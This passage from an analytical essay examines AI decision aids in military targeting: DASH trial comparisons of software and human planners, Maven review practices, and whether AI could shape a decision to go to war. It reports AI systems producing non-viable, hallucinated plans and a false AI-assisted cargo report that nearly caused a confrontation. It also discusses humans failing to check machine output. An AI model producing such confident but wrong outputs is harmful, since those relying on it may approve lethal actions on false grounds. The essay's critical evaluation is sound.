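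Suppose a strict threshold produces 300 names, of whom 270 are fighters and 30 are civilians. A looser one produces 600 names, of whom 420 are fighters and 180 are civilians. If the reviewers have 50 hours, they can spend 10 minutes on each name from the strict list but only 5 on each name from the loose one, which also has six times as many mistakes for them to find.

If a commander chooses a loose threshold, replacing the software with a more cautious reviewer would not undo that choice. Similarly, whoever sets the confidence level at which the software warns the president of an attack makes part of the president's decision in advance, probably with plenty of time to think.

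### Human and machine plans in the DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people and software directly in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for each of the second and third trials, both held in Las Vegas in 2025. The second trial's task was to match weapons to targets. In the third, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to problems such as an airstrike or a disabled Navy ship adrift.

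| | Second trial: choosing weapons | Third trial: planning a response |
|---|---|---|
| Time, people | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Usable plans, people | About the same accuracy as the software | 48% |
| Usable plans, software | 70% for one tool, before a correction | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude provided the times for the second trial. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he also said that the software produced ten plans and the people produced three, but that not all of the plans were viable. For example, the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that would block the weapon's view. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that one change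 to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

The official results of the third trial, in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, strongly favor the software, 97 percent to 48 percent, but the comparison overstates the software's advantage. The first figure is for the best tool, while the second is for the people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, described other differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reworked all of it into a form its software could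 process. People often forgot details that the software retained.

The result still has some value because a real crisis also brings unfamiliar problems and tired staff, and software that retains every page of a briefing would help. But a company may not have time to clean up the data first in a real crisis. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

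The time saved also depends on how many plans people check. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan and stops at the first usable one, the third trial's figures give a total of about 3 minutes with the best tool and about 23 with human planners. Checking ten machine plans before choosing would raise the tool's total to about 21 minutes and almost eliminate its advantage. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking all the solutions to one problem at two minutes each would take about ten hours, so in practice the software would have to choose which ones people saw.

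Participants and organizers had different hopes for the saved time. Ohlund said after the second trial that the output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", meaning several strikes at once. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third trial, hoped to free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The published results cover how quickly plans appeared and how many were usable, but not how anyone used the saved time.

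### Missing comparisons and missing logs

None of these cases has a good comparison group. To tell whether Maven makes targeting more or less careful, researchers would need similar targets that went through the older process under the same deadline. The Iran case has no such targets, and the 2003 Iraq cell does not provide them either, because it faced a different enemy under different rules.

In an exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps could hide schools and clinics among the practice targets, have some cells use Maven and others the older process, and count how many of the protected sites each group approved. If one group approved 10 percent of them and the other 20 percent, about 200 hidden sites per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Without the hidden sites, a high approval rate could mean either that the reviewers were careless or that the target list was very good.

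Software logs would be more direct evidence about decision time. A program that routes requests up the chain of command can record when a reviewer opened a target, which images they viewed, and when the approval came. Comparing those records from before and after a new feature was introduced would show whether people used the saved minutes for review. Researchers outside the military have no access to these logs, so they have had to rely on officials who want to show progress, companies that sell the software, and anonymous sources with their own views about who was to blame.

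### From approving a target to going to war

An officer who approves targets is working within a war that a head of government has already ordered. The officer checks one building after another to determine whether it is a barracks or a school, which is much like the task in the aircraft experiments with cadets and civilians. Findings about this work, like the laboratory results, apply less well to a president's single decision to start a war.

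That difference weakens one of the dangers, because a president can't use saved time to start more wars in the way a targeting staff can use it to carry out ten times as many strikes. A president could still use the saved hours to give the order sooner. The evidence from Iran bears on that only indirectly, because it suggests that an organization that measures itself by speed will probably use saved time to go faster, and a White House is under different pressures from a targeting cell.

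The missing alerts in the Minab case are a closer parallel to a president's situation. A president's advisers might also assume that the software would have flagged any outdated intelligence, and the president would have even less chance than an analyst to check the database.

There is no well-documented case of a head of government using an AI decision aid to decide whether to go to war. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes how the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly caused a confrontation between nuclear powers during the war with Iran, but the operation was a boarding. Tehran Times' *Time magazine exposes recklessness at the heart of Trump’s warmongering* relays a report that Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, weeks before American forces seized him. The newspaper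 is Iranian and openly hostile to Trump. Even if its account is accurate, it doesn't show that he would have decided differently, or later, without the chatbot.

Targeting software might also influence a decision for war without advising the president. Feldstein thinks the war with Iran surprised leaders because they had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A president who hears that the military can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a short war. In the earlier calculation, that belief would lower the threshold for striking first. Testing Feldstein's interpretation would require records of what Trump's advisers told him before February 28.
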